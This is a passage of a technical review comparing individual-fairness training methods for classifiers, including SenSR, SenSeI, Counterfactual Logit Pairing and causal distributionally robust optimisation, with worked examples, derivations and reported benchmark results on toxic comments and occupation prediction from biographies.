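The same duality argument turns this into a search over a single number. If D and d change continuously as people move, R(h) equals the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

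λε + (1/n) Σᵢ maxₓ [D(h(xᵢ), h(x)) − λ d(xᵢ, x)].

This is SenSR's dual formula with D(h(xᵢ), h(x)) in place of ℓ(h(x), yᵢ), except that SenSR's cost squares the fair distance. Yurochkin and Sun squared it too in their experiments. For D they used the mean squared difference between logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

The earlier worked audit shows the effect of removing the label. The model's score is x₁ + 2x₂, the only person is at (1, 0), and ε = 0.01 limits the squared change in x₂. If D is the absolute difference in scores, the worst counterpart is at (−1, −0.1), where the score is −1.2 instead of 1, so SenSeI's penalty R(h) is 2.2 for either label. With label 1, SenSR's adversary can also raise the loss by 2.2. With label −1, the loss equals the score and x₁ is already at its highest value, so the adversary can only raise x₂ by 0.1, which adds 0.2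 to the loss, even though the model depends on the sensitive feature just as much.

### The training steps

Each round of SenSeI has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of records at random.
2. For each person xᵢ in the batch, find the counterpart xᵢ* that maximises D(h(xᵢ), h(x)) − λ d(xᵢ, x).
3. Change λ to max{0, λ − ηρ(ε − m)}, where m is the average distance between the people and their counterparts and η is a step size.
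4. Shift the model's weights a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the average of ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρD(h(xᵢ), h(xᵢ*)).

The update to λ works as it does in SenSR. The last step differs more from SenSR's, because it pulls the outputs for the two people towards each other and uses the label only for the original person.

In the worked audit with label 1, let the model's weights be θ₁ on the sensitive feature and θ₂ on the relevant one. At λ = 5 the search moves the person to (−1, −0.2). The ordinary loss is −θ₁ and the output gap is 2θ₁ + 0.2θ₂. If SenSeI weights the gap by ρ = 1, its total loss is θ₁ + 0.2θ₂. This equals SenSR's loss at the moved point, so the two methods update the model identically. The robust loss always equals the ordinary loss plus the rise that the adversary causes, so SenSR in effect fixes the weight on that rise at 1, while SenSeI lets the user choose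 the weight. If ρ were below 0.5 here, the ordinary loss would outweigh the penalty on θ₁, and training would increase θ₁.

### Distributional individual fairness

Yurochkin and Sun call a model (ε, δ)-distributionally individually fair if R(h) ≤ δ. Every model that satisfies Dwork and colleagues' rule, D ≤ L · d for all pairs, satisfies this definition with δ = Lε. This follows from averaging both sides of the rule over any pairing the adversary may choose. The average distance is at most ε, so the average output gap is at most Lε.

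The reverse doesn't hold, because the new definition limits an average and applies at only one radius. Suppose ε = δ = 0.05, and the output is an applicant's chance of a callback. Under Dwork and colleagues' rule, changing a name can't alter anyone's chance, because the two versions of the applicant are at distance zero. The distributional definition could allow a change of name to lower every applicant's chance by five percentage points, or to lower it from 100% to zero for one applicant in 20.

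The definition is also stricter because the adversary may move some people farther than ε. Suppose a model gives an output of 0 below a cut-off and 1 above it (smoothed very slightly to keep it continuous). One person is 2 units below the cut-off and another is 10 units below. If nobody may move more than 1 unit, no output changes. But if only the average move is limited to 1 unit, the adversary can move the first person 2 units to the cut-off and leave the second in place, which gives an average gap of about 0.5.

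A person's worst gap is the largest difference between their output and that of anyone within distance ε. The adversary could move each person to whoever produces their worst gap, since no move would exceed ε. The average worst gap is therefore at most R(h), and so at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the share of people whose worst gap is τ or more is at most δ/τ. With δ = 0.02, at most 20% of applicants can have a comparable person whose chance differs by ten points or more. Guaranteeing a share of at most 1% would require δ = 0.001.

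A model that gives everyone the same output has a penalty of zero, so it satisfies the definition with δ = 0. Yurochkin and Sun accept this because the definition lets a developer measure fairness separately from accuracy, whereas SenSR's robust loss combines the two. The developer can therefore compute R(h) for loan applicants before anyone knows whether they will repay.

Yurochkin and Sun also argue that requiring similar outputs is stronger than requiring similar losses. If the loss changes gradually with the output, two people with similar outputs and the same label must have similar losses. The converse fails, as in the worked audit with label −1, where the worst-case rise in loss was small but the output gap was large.

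A low penalty doesn't guarantee that comparable people get the same decision. For example, halving all of a classifier's logits cuts the squared penalty to a quarter without changing any decisions. The ordinary loss discourages this because it is lower when correct predictions are more confident, but a developer should still check how often decisions differ between comparable people.

The search for counterparts can also stop too early, which makes the measured penalty too low. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, train with an upper bound instead. They use the same name for a somewhat different quantity. They take each person's largest output gap within a fixed fair distance, then average these gaps over the worst population in a transport ball. To bound one person's gap, they draw a box around everyone within the fixed distance and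 calculate the range of outputs the network could give inside it. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary predictions. An earlier method that guaranteed fairness for every possible input could take 12 hours to train a network with 32 hidden units.

For some metrics, the upper bound from the box can be far above the true gap. If the sensitive direction mixes a name score with years of experience, for example, people at distance zero can differ widely in both features. A box that contains them all must cover a wide range of each, so it also includes people whose experience differs in ways that the metric counts as relevant.

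### Word swaps instead of a search

For text, a developer can create comparable inputs directly by changing a word. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a classifier that rates how likely an online comment is to be toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Their method, Counterfactual Logit Pairing (CLP), minimises

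the sum over comments x of ℓ(f(x), y) + ρ · average over swaps x′ of |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where f(x) is the predicted probability and g(x) is the logit behind it. The swaps replace an identity word, such as "gay", with another from a fixed list. To save time, training picks one random swap for each comment in place of the full average. This penalty enforces a special case of Dwork and colleagues' rule, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe it, in which the model compares a person only with a copy that has a different sensitive attribute.

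Garg and colleagues also tried two simpler methods. One added comments with swapped identity words to the training data and kept their original labels. The other replaced every identity word with the same placeholder. The table shows the predicted chance that a sentence is toxic. "Christian" was not among the words used in training.

| Sentence (2018 results) | Ordinary training | Swapped comments added | Placeholder | CLP, ρ = 5 |
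|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 98% | 82% | 61% | 14% |
| Some people are straight | 2% | 11% | 61% | 14% |
| Some people are Christian | 4% | 2% | 16% | 14% |

Adding swapped comments to the training data resembles SenSR, but with random alterations instead of the worst ones, and it left most of the gap between swaps. On real non-toxic comments, CLP almost eliminated the average gap for the 35 words used in training, cutting it from 0.140 to 0.002. For words held back from training, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

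Swapping one identity word for another should sometimes change the prediction. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult and "That's so straight" is not, so penalising the difference between their predictions can make a classifier miss abuse. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid this by applying the penalty only to comments labelled non-toxic. This had little effect, because the model learned to represent all identity words almost identically and so failed to distinguish between them in toxic comments too.

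CLP doesn't search for the worst case. Suppose a comment has 34 possible swaps, and one changes the logit by 3.4 while the others don't change it at all. The average gap is 0.1, and a randomly chosen swap has a 1 in 34 chance of being the one that matters. A worst-case search over the same swaps would find the gap of 3.4 every time.

CLP needs a way to write realistic counterfactuals, and SenSeI needs a fair metric. Word lists provide a way to write counterfactuals for text, but Yurochkin and Sun did not test CLP on the Adult dataset because they saw no clear way to define counterfactuals there. For instance, changing only the recorded gender could produce a woman listed as a husband.

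The two requirements can come from the same source. For their test on toxic comments, Yurochkin and Sun took 25 identity words, swapped them within comments and converted each version into a list of 768 numbers with BERT, a language model. They then used FACE, which learns a metric from groups of comparable examples, to find the 25 directions along which the versions differed most. They set ε to zero, so the adversary could move comments only along these directions.

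SenSeI can use such directions to alter any comment, including one that contains none of the listed words, for which CLP's penalty is zero. However, SenSeI's adversary moves through BERT's embedding space and may reach points that correspond to no sentence, whereas CLP always compares real sentences.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to models that write free text. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. The penalties apply only to pairs where the difference should not affect the answer. This addresses the problem raised by "That's so gay" more directly than Garg and colleagues' rule did.

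One penalty compares the probabilities that the model gives to each next word under the two prompts, but it also penalises harmless differences, such as a change of pronoun. Another uses a reward model, a separate model that scores the quality of answers, and penalises ½(μ − μ′)², where μ and μ′ are the average scores under the two prompts. The reward model may score the same answer differently for men and women, so a further version rewrites one set of answers to match the other prompt and scores both sets under that prompt. The averages can be equal even when treatment is unequal, for example if one group always gets adequate answers and the other gets a mixture of excellent and poor ones.

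### The same choice in adversarial robustness

Researchers who protect image classifiers face the same choice between training on altered inputs and penalising a change in output. Mądry and colleagues took the first approach. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a penalty method called TRADES, which minimises the average of

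ℓ(f(x), y) + ρ · the maximum of ℓ(f(x), f(x′)) over images x′ close to x.

The first term compares the output for the original image with the image's label. The second compares the outputs for the original and altered images, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled images. SenSeI's objective has the same structure, but it uses a fair metric and limits the average distance rather than the distance for each image.

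Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES by splitting the error under attack into the ordinary error and the share of images that the model classifies correctly but an attack could push across the decision boundary. Reducing one part can increase the other. In their example, the correct label alternates between narrow strips of the input range. A classifier that follows the strips makes no ordinary errors, but an attack can make it fail on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The weight ρ sets the relative importance of the two parts.

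On CIFAR-10 in 2019, TRADES with ρ = 1 had 88.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.1% under attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method. With ρ = 6, TRADES had 84.9% and 56.6%. A penalty can therefore outperform training on altered inputs when the alterations are small pixel changes. These differ greatly from the long moves that a fair metric allows.

In TRADES, the second term is at its minimum when x′ equals x, so its slope there is zero and a gradient search that starts at the original image never moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the starting point. SenSeI's squared output gap also has zero slope at the original person, so its search has to start elsewhere too. SenSR rarely has this problem, because the loss against a label usually has some slope at the original point.

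CLP takes its name and its penalty from adversarial logit pairing, another defence for image classifiers. That method uses labels to find the altered image with the highest loss, then penalises the gap between that image's logits and the original's. TRADES and SenSeI instead search for the input that maximises the output gap.

### Rankings and recorded neighbours

A search engine for recruiters ranks a whole set of candidates at once, so a fair ranking method has to compare sets. If every candidate's gender were changed, for example, the ranking should stay the same. Bower, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Individually Fair Ranking*, adapted SenSeI to this task as SenSTIR. They define the distance between two sets of candidates as the transport distance under the fair metric, so two sets are at distance zero if each candidate in one has a counterpart at distance zero in the other. The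 adversary alters whole sets, keeping the average distance between the original and altered sets within a limit ε. The penalty is half the squared difference between the model's scores for the candidates before and after the change.

The training loop otherwise follows SenSeI's, but the published algorithm has the wrong sign in its update of λ. As printed, the update lowers λ after the adversary has moved too far, which would let the adversary move even farther in the next round. Anyone implementing SenSTIR from the paper should use SenSeI's update.

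Some recent penalties need no adversary because they compare only people in the data. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) concerns applicants who change their features to get a better decision, for example by opening extra accounts to improve a credit score. Its penalty is the average difference in output over all pairs of people within a chosen distance of each other, where one member of each pair has already made such changes.

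Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with an average of their neighbours' predictions, weighted towards closer neighbours, and penalise the mean squared difference. Each person's difference shows whether their prediction is unusual, whereas a penalty on pairs shows only which pairs differ. If every pair of neighbours satisfies Dwork and colleagues' rule, each person's difference from the average is at most L times the largest distance between neighbours.

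But differences from individual neighbours can cancel out. If an applicant has a 50% chance of approval and two equally close neighbours have chances of 20% and 80%, the neighbours' average is 50% and the penalty for that applicant is zero. A penalty on pairs would count both gaps of 30 points. On Adult, the two kinds of penalty gave almost the same accuracy at similar levels of inconsistency, and both were more accurate than SenSeI. However, Zhao and Ng measured inconsistency with the score that their own penalty reduces.

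Their penalty also depends on who else is in the data. A person with no neighbours within the chosen distance is compared only with themselves, so the penalty for that person is zero whatever the model predicts. SenSeI's adversary can still test how the model treats such a person by creating a counterpart.

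## Trading accuracy for fairness

A model that treats comparable people more alike often fits the training labels less closely, so a developer may want to choose how much accuracy to give up. Yurochkin and Sun argue that SenSeI's penalty allows this choice but SenSR does not. The developer can raise the weight ρ of SenSeI's penalty in small steps. SenSR's main setting is the radius ε, and its robust loss combines accuracy and fairness in a single number.

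Yurochkin and Sun tested the claim on the synthetic data with biased labels. The data are points in a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. The fair metric ignored horizontal position, so a fair classifier needed a horizontal boundary, but the probability of each class also changed from left to right. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer at several values of ρ. At low values the boundary followed the biased labels, and it gradually rotated to horizontal as ρ rose. SenSR gave a horizontal boundary at every radius they tried, including zero.

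Yurochkin and Sun's explanation is that the adversary can always move points sideways at no transport cost, which raises the loss sharply unless the boundary is horizontal. The test shows that ρ works as a control but gives little reason to want one, because every intermediate boundary is a compromise with labels that they themselves call biased. A developer who knew about the bias would want the horizontal boundary, which SenSR finds without tuning.

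### A model with one weight

A smaller example, from neither paper, shows where the difference arises. Let x be a sensitive feature that equals 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, and let ξ be a random term, independent of x, that takes the same two values with equal chance. The label is y = x + ξ, so it is 2 for a quarter of people, −2 for another quarter and 0 for the rest. The model predicts a·x, and its loss is the squared error (y − ax)². The fair metric does not depend on x, so a fair model has a = 0, and the adversary can freely move anyone to any x between −1 and 1.

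Ordinary training minimises an average loss of 1 + (1 − a)², which gives a = 1. The predictions for the two groups then differ by 2.

SenSeI's penalty compares each person with the counterpart whose output differs most. That counterpart is at the other end of the range, so the squared gap is (2a)² = 4a². Training minimises 1 + (1 − a)² + 4ρa², and the solution is

a = 1/(1 + 4ρ).

The weight is 0.5 when ρ = 0.25 and 0.2 when ρ = 1. By changing ρ, the developer can set the weight to any value between 0 and 1, but never to exactly 0.

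In DRO, the adversary moves each person to the x that puts the prediction farthest from their label. The error is then |y| + |a|, and its mean square is 2 + 2|a| + a², which is lowest at a = 0. The radius has no effect because the model's only feature moves freely.

For weights between 0 and 1, the robust loss exceeds the ordinary loss by exactly 4a, which is the increase the adversary can cause. As a rises from 0, this gap grows by 4 per unit, while the ordinary loss initially falls by 2 per unit. SenSR always gives the gap a weight of 1, as the comparison with SenSeI's training steps showed, but here a weight of ½ would be enough to bring a down to 0.

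### Why free movement always favours the fully fair model

The same result holds for other losses and for models with more than one weight. We can turn any model that uses a sensitive feature into one that ignores it by always using 0 in place of the person's actual value. If the adversary can cause some loss in the new model by moving a person to a certain point, it can cause the same loss in the original by also setting the sensitive feature to 0, which adds no distance. The new model's robust loss is therefore never higher than the original's, at any radius.

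The argument holds only if the copy is a model that training could have produced. Linear models meet this condition because they can set a weight to zero, and neural networks meet it because they can do the same in their first layer. The same holds for sensitive directions that mix several features.

SenSR lets inputs move without limit along the sensitive directions. These moves can't change the output of a model that first projects those directions out, so at radius zero that model's robust loss equals its ordinary loss. SenSR at radius zero therefore has the same best model as ordinary training on the projected data. At a positive radius, its best model is the one DRO with ordinary distance would choose on the projected data. SenSR's advantage over projection in the sentiment experiment must therefore come from its positive radius or from imperfect training.

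With a radius of zero, SenSeI is equivalent to ordinary training at ρ = 0. As ρ grows, it approaches the fully fair model that projection produces, which is also the model SenSR produces at radius zero.

The published SenSR code can still stop short of that end, because its step settings limit the size of the free moves. In the one-weight example, if the search can shift x by at most 0.5 from its recorded value, and nothing else bounds x, the robust loss is lowest at a = 0.4. If the search can shift x by 1 or more, the loss is lowest at a = 0. A short search can therefore produce an unintended compromise, so a developer whose SenSR model still treats comparable people differently should first try a longer search.

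### Two ways to loosen DRO

A developer who wants a compromise can keep the adversary and mix the two losses, giving the ordinary loss a weight of 1 − α and the robust loss a weight of α. In the example, the mixture equals 2 − 2(1 − 2α)a + a² for weights between 0 and 1. Its lowest point is

a = 1 − 2α for α up to ½, and a = 0 beyond that.

The argument about the copy no longer applies, because ignoring the sensitive feature can raise the ordinary loss. SenSR's training loop would need only a small change, so that each update combines the gradient at the original people with the gradient at the moved people.

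The other way is to charge for movement along x. Suppose that changing x by some amount costs κ times the square of the change, and that x can now take any value. The radius ε then limits the average squared change in x to ε/κ. Write s = √(ε/κ) for the typical change that this allows. The adversary does most damage by moving each person in proportion to their current error, and the worst-case loss is

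(√(1 + (1 − a)²) + s|a|)².

For s below about 0.71, this is lowest when the weight a is 1 − s/√(1 − s²). The weight is 0.42 at s = 0.5 and 0 for s above about 0.71. Restricting x to between −1 and 1 raises the weight at s = 0.5 to 0.54 but doesn't change the cut-off. The radius is now a tuning parameter, like ρ.

| Training rule | Setting | Weight a | Gap between the groups' predictions | Ordinary loss |
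|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty | ρ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Penalty | ρ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.64 |
| DRO, free movement | any radius | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed losses | α = 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Mixed losses | α = 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.64 |
| DRO, priced movement | s = 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.07 |
| DRO, priced movement | s = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 1.33 |

Yurochkin and Sun are therefore right about SenSR as originally defined, but the rigidity comes from combining free movement with an unmixed loss, and DRO requires neither. In a model with only one weight, the same trade-offs between accuracy and fairness are also available under every rule, so a gap of 0.4 comes with the same accuracy under a penalty as under mixed losses. In a model with many weights, two rules could leave the same gap but differ in accuracy, and only experiments can show which does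 better.

Only a fairly large κ makes a difference. At ε = 0.01, κ = 0.04 gives s = 0.5. The earlier audit of a slightly wrong metric used κ = 0.001, which gives s = 3.2. This is far above the cut-off, so a small metric error of that kind would leave the fully fair model in place.

### What the radius controls in a linear model

If the radius doesn't set the compromise on sensitive features, it must do something else. Ehyaei and colleagues give exact formulas for linear models that show what. Let ε limit the average of dᵖ, so that p = 2 corresponds to SenSR's squared cost. For squared error (with p = 2), the hinge loss used in support vector machines and several related losses, they prove that the worst-case loss is

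(C^(1/p) + ε^(1/p) · ‖w‖)ᵖ.

C is the highest loss among a person and their counterfactual twins, averaged over everyone. The list of the model's weights on the non-sensitive background terms, such as a person's talent for study, is w. Its size ‖w‖ is the most the model's score can change per unit of distance moved.

A second theorem covers a wider range of losses, but only when ε limits the average distance itself (p = 1). The worst-case loss is then C + εK‖w‖, where K is the steepest slope of the loss. The logistic loss qualifies, because its slope approaches 1 for badly wrong predictions and never exceeds it. When both theorems apply, they give the same worst-case loss. Both assume that non-sensitive features can take any value. If the features have limits, the true worst case can be lower, because with p = 1, for instance, the adversary may need to move a tiny share of the population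 extremely far.

In both formulas, ε multiplies only the non-sensitive weights. The sensitive part is in C, which is the same at every radius. To see the effect, suppose that ξ in the one-weight example is a relevant feature that the model can use, so that the prediction is ax + bξ. With p = 2, the worst-case loss is (√C + √ε · |b|)², where C is the average of (|y − bξ| + |a|)². The best a is 0 at every radius, but b depends on ε:

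| Radius ε | Weight on sensitive x | Weight on relevant ξ | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Raising SenSR's radius reduces the weight on the relevant feature. A developer who raises it to make a model fairer may therefore get one that makes less use of legitimate information, even though the gap between groups was already zero. A positive radius is still useful if the metric has missed part of a sensitive direction, as it probably had for names in the sentiment experiment.

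The term with ‖w‖ penalises large weights, like the penalties statisticians add to ordinary regression to prevent overfitting, so for linear models DRO is partly a penalty method itself. The formula also removes the need for an adversarial search. If the sensitive attribute has two values, a program can compute the loss for each person and their twin, keep the larger one, average the results and combine them with the weight penalty. Ehyaei and colleagues expect this to be faster than solving the original problem. A developer could also replace C with a mixture of the ordinary loss and the twin loss to restore control over the sensitive part.

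The weights in w apply to the background terms, so they can differ from the weights a developer sees in the model. In the earlier causal example, substituting the equation for education into the one for income gives I = 3G + 2U_E + U_I, where G is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A model that uses only income, with a weight of 1, has weights of 2 and 1 on the two talents and a hidden weight of 3 on gender. A man therefore scores 3 points higher than his twin, even though gender is not an input. To give twins the same score while keeping the weight on income, the model needs gender as an input with a weight of −3.

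Ehyaei and colleagues also consider a sensitive attribute with an unlimited range. The worst-case loss is then finite only if the total weight on that attribute, including its effects through other features, is zero. They note that sensitive attributes in real data always have a limited range. Under the formula, a model can then depend on the attribute, but by the argument about the copy, doing so never lowers the robust loss.

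### Causal models that are not linear

For other models, Ehyaei and colleagues prove a version of the duality formula that separates the free moves from the costly ones. The worst-case loss is the minimum, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λε + (1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ max_Δ [ℓ(twin a of person i, shifted by Δ) − λ‖Δ‖ᵖ].

The first maximum is over the values a of the sensitive attribute, and changing this attribute carries no penalty. The second is over changes Δ to the resulting twin's non-sensitive background terms, with a penalty of λ‖Δ‖ᵖ. The causal equations determine all later effects.

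In the causal example, the adversary can raise the talent for study by 0.05 for either the man or his twin. With p = 2, either change incurs a penalty of 0.0025λ, because switching gender adds no penalty. If the sensitive attribute has causes in the model, those causal links are cut in the theorem before the attribute is changed.

Blanchet and Murthy's theorem doesn't cover fair metrics, which can put two different points at distance zero. Ehyaei and colleagues therefore first replace each person's loss with the highest loss among their twins. The new loss depends only on the non-sensitive background terms, where only identical points are at distance zero, so the theorem applies.

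A gradient search can get stuck at local peaks in free directions. The separation also helps with this when the sensitive attribute has only a few values, because a program can check every value and use gradients only for the search over Δ. This requires causal equations for computing each person's twins. It doesn't work for SenSR's text experiments, because a sensitive direction learned from word vectors has infinitely many positions.

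For small radii, Ehyaei and colleagues also give an approximation that needs no search over Δ. It requires a smooth loss, smooth causal equations and background terms with a limited range. With p = 2, the worst-case loss is approximately

C + √ε · S,

with an error that shrinks in proportion to ε. To compute S, take the steepest slope of the loss among each person's twins, square it, average the squares over everyone and take the square root. In the earlier worked audit, the loss on the worst twin was 1 and its slope in the relevant feature was 2, so the formula gives 1 + 2√ε. This matches the exact answer, because that model is linear. As in the linear formulas, the radius affects only the slope in non-sensitive terms and leaves C alone.

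The approximation can be too high when the twin with the highest loss isn't the one with the steepest slope. Suppose a person's loss is always 1, while their twin's loss equals a relevant feature z, which lies between −1 and 1 and is 0 for both of them. Neither loss can exceed 1, so the worst case is 1 at every radius. At ε = 0.01 the formula gives 1.1, because it adds a term based on the twin's slope to the person's own loss. The published proof maximises the loss and the slope separately, but both must come from the same twin. In general, the formula is therefore safer to use as an upper bound on the worst case, up to the same small error.

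### When a compromise is unwanted

For some decisions, a method that allows no trade-off between accuracy and fairness has an advantage. Dwork and colleagues' rule requires that people at distance zero receive the same output, so any change in output along a free direction breaks it. In the one-weight example, the penalty with ρ = 1 leaves a gap of 0.4 between the outputs for people at distance zero.

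If a model made such a compromise and halved the gap in callback rates from the résumé experiment, 1,000 applicants with African-American-sounding names would still receive 16 fewer callbacks than 1,000 equally qualified applicants with white-sounding names. If the law forbids an employer to take race into account, a smaller effect of race is still a violation. Users may demand the same strictness. Yurochkin and colleagues want a sentiment classifier to give every name the same score, and a customer whose review mentions a coworker's name has no reason to accept less. If a method has no setting for trading fairness against accuracy, a developer also can't use one to quietly weaken the fairness requirement after seeing the accuracy figures.

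A rule against using gender can also conflict with equal treatment of twins. The income model above needs a weight of −3 on gender to give twins the same score. If a law bars gender as an input, the developer has to change how the model uses education and income instead. For example, a weight of 1 on income and −3 on education gives twins equal scores, but it also gives better-educated people lower scores than others with the same income. The developer therefore has to know which requirement applies.

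The case for a compromise is stronger when people disagree about whether a feature such as education should count. Assigning a distance to changes in the disputed direction makes the developer's judgement explicit, so others can challenge it. In the one-weight example, κ = 0.04 makes a change in x from −1 to 1 count as much as a change of 0.4 in a relevant feature. If that feature is years of experience, the developer is treating the change as equal to about five months of experience. Few people would accept that equivalence for race, but some might accept it for a disputed part of education.

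The weight ρ is harder to interpret. Yurochkin and Sun used ρ = 5 for two text tasks and ρ = 40 for Adult, but a reader can't tell from either value how differently the model may treat comparable people. A developer can instead choose the largest acceptable gap first, then train with several values of ρ until the model meets it. In the example, a limit of 0.4 leads to ρ = 1.

How much accuracy a strict fairness rule sacrifices depends on what the labels measure. In the one-weight example, removing x from the model doubles the loss from 1 to 2. If y is the amount that a borrower repays, the lender's predictions become less accurate. But suppose y is a recruiter's rating, ξ is the applicant's true ability and x is the recruiter's prejudice. Measured against true ability, the model's average squared error is 1 + a², so the fully fair model has an error of 1 and the ordinary model has an error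 of 2. The fair model therefore predicts ability more accurately, even though it has the higher error when tested on the recruiter's ratings.

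## Measured performance

Most of the direct evidence comparing DRO with fairness penalties comes from three experiments on toxic comments, biographies and incomes, which Yurochkin and Sun published with SenSeI in 2020 and 2021. In all three, they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer on features that stayed fixed during training. For the two text tasks, the features came from BERT, which is much smaller than current language models.

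### Measures of accuracy and fairness

Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, matters here because more than 80% of the comments in the toxicity data are non-toxic. A classifier that labels every comment non-toxic has an ordinary accuracy above 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Prediction consistency measures how often a decision stays the same after a change that should not matter. For the toxicity task, Yurochkin and Sun created 49 more versions of every test comment containing at least one of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "muslim", by swapping in the other words. A comment counts as consistent only if the classifier makes the same decision on all 50 versions.

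Garg and colleagues introduced the counterfactual token score, which uses predicted probabilities instead of decisions. In this experiment, it is the standard deviation of the predicted probability of toxicity across a comment's 50 versions, averaged over comments. A lower score is better.

The two fairness measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier flags any comment with a predicted chance above 50%. If half the versions of a comment get 10% and the other half get 20%, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, but no version is flagged. If the predictions are instead 49% and 51%, the standard deviation is only 1 point, but the comment is inconsistent because only half its versions are flagged.

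### Toxic comments

The comments came from a public Kaggle competition. Many of the toxic comments attack particular groups, so an ordinary classifier learns to treat words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity. Yurochkin and Sun extracted features with a copy of BERT fine-tuned on 500,000 other comments, then trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on those features.

The experiment used ten random splits of the data, each with 70% for training and 30% for testing. In each run, the fair methods could use only 25 of the 50 identity words, chosen at random. SenSR and SenSeI learned their fair metric from those words, while Counterfactual Logit Pairing (CLP) swapped them directly. The test used all 50 words, so the results partly reflect how well the fair methods handle the 25 words they could not use.

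| Method (2021 results) | Balanced accuracy | Prediction consistency | Counterfactual token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.807 ± 0.002 | 0.621 ± 0.014 | 0.072 ± 0.002 |
| SenSR | 0.794 ± 0.003 | 0.729 ± 0.044 | 0.043 ± 0.005 |
| CLP, ρ = 5 | 0.795 ± 0.006 | 0.763 ± 0.048 | 0.032 ± 0.006 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 5 | 0.791 ± 0.005 | 0.773 ± 0.043 | 0.029 ± 0.005 |

With ordinary training, swapping identity words could change the decision on 379 of every 1,000 comments that contained such words. SenSR reduced this number to 271, CLP to 237 and SenSeI to 227, and each lost between 1.2 and 1.6 points of balanced accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy across comments about nine identity groups also fell, from 8.1 points with ordinary training to 5.9 with SenSR, 5.6 with CLP and 5.2 with SenSeI.

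Yurochkin and Sun conclude that their penalty, SenSeI, enforces individual fairness more effectively than adversarial training (SenSR). The two methods had nearly the same balanced accuracy here, so SenSeI did not achieve its higher consistency by giving up much more accuracy. But the size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper does not define the figures after the ± signs. If they are standard deviations over the ten runs, the 0.044 difference in consistency is about 2.3 standard errors and is probably real. If they are already standard errors, as in the 2019 paper on SenSR, it is only 0.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

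The two methods differ more clearly on the counterfactual token score, by at least two standard errors on either reading. However, this score favours SenSeI, because less confident predictions lower both its penalty and the score, even if no decision changes.

Consistency varied about three times as much between runs for the fair methods as for ordinary training, probably because a method's performance on the other 25 words depends on which 25 were randomly chosen for training. If the methods used the same words in each run, comparing them run by run would remove much of this noise, but the paper reports only overall figures.

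SenSR and SenSeI both used a transport ball of radius zero here, with the same number and size of search steps. The experiment therefore compares the two objectives and doesn't test whether either method benefits from a larger ball.

At radius zero, the ideal SenSR model is the same as one trained ordinarily after projecting out the 25 sensitive directions. That model ignores those directions, so no penalty can make it fairer along them. SenSeI's advantage must therefore come either from real word swaps also moving comments in other directions, or from SenSR's search and training falling short of the ideal. Yurochkin and Sun did not include projection in this experiment, so we can't tell whether either adversary was worth the extra computation.

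### Logit pairing without a worst-case search

CLP was more consistent than SenSR even though it picks its word swaps at random. Comparing each with SenSeI suggests that penalising the difference in outputs mattered more than finding the worst counterpart. CLP and SenSeI used the same penalty, the mean squared difference between logits, with the same weight, but chose the counterpart for each comment differently. Their consistency differed by only 0.010. SenSR and SenSeI ran the same kind of search but trained on different objectives, and their consistency differed by 0.044.

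Another explanation is that CLP was trained on the kind of change that the test measured. Its training used real sentences with swapped identity words, including half the words in the test, whereas SenSR was trained on altered BERT features. A fourth method, trained on random word swaps with the original labels, would help to separate the two explanations. If it did as well as CLP, the realistic swaps would explain CLP's result. Garg and colleagues tried such a method on their own data in 2018, and it left most of the gap between identity words, which favours the first explanation.

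### Occupations from biographies

Recruiters can find candidates with classifiers that predict people's occupations from their online biographies. If most surgeons in the training data are men, such a classifier may overlook female surgeons. Yurochkin and Sun tested this on Bias in Bios, a collection of 400,000 biographies from 28 occupations, again with BERT features and ten random splits.

The fair metric was learned from pairs of biographies that differed only in gendered pronouns. The test pairs also differed in titles such as "Mr", and in the second version a random name of the other gender replaced the person's name. A biography counts as consistent if the classifier predicts the same occupation for both versions. SenSR and SenSeI both used a radius of 0.1.

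| Method (2021 results) | Balanced accuracy | Prediction consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.842 | 0.942 | 0.120 |
| SenSR | 0.842 | 0.976 | 0.087 |
| CLP, ρ = 5 | 0.841 | 0.974 | 0.087 |
| SenSeI, ρ = 5 | 0.843 | 0.977 | 0.086 |

To calculate the gender gap, Yurochkin and Sun found the share of men and the share of women in each occupation whom the classifier identified correctly. They squared the difference for each occupation, averaged the squares and took the square root.

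The three fair methods performed almost equally on the biographies. They cut the share of predictions that changed with gender from 5.8% to between 2.3% and 2.6%, and the difference in consistency between SenSR and SenSeI was no larger than the reported spread of 0.001. High consistency is easier to reach on biographies than on toxic comments, because each biography has only one altered version, compared with 49 for each comment.

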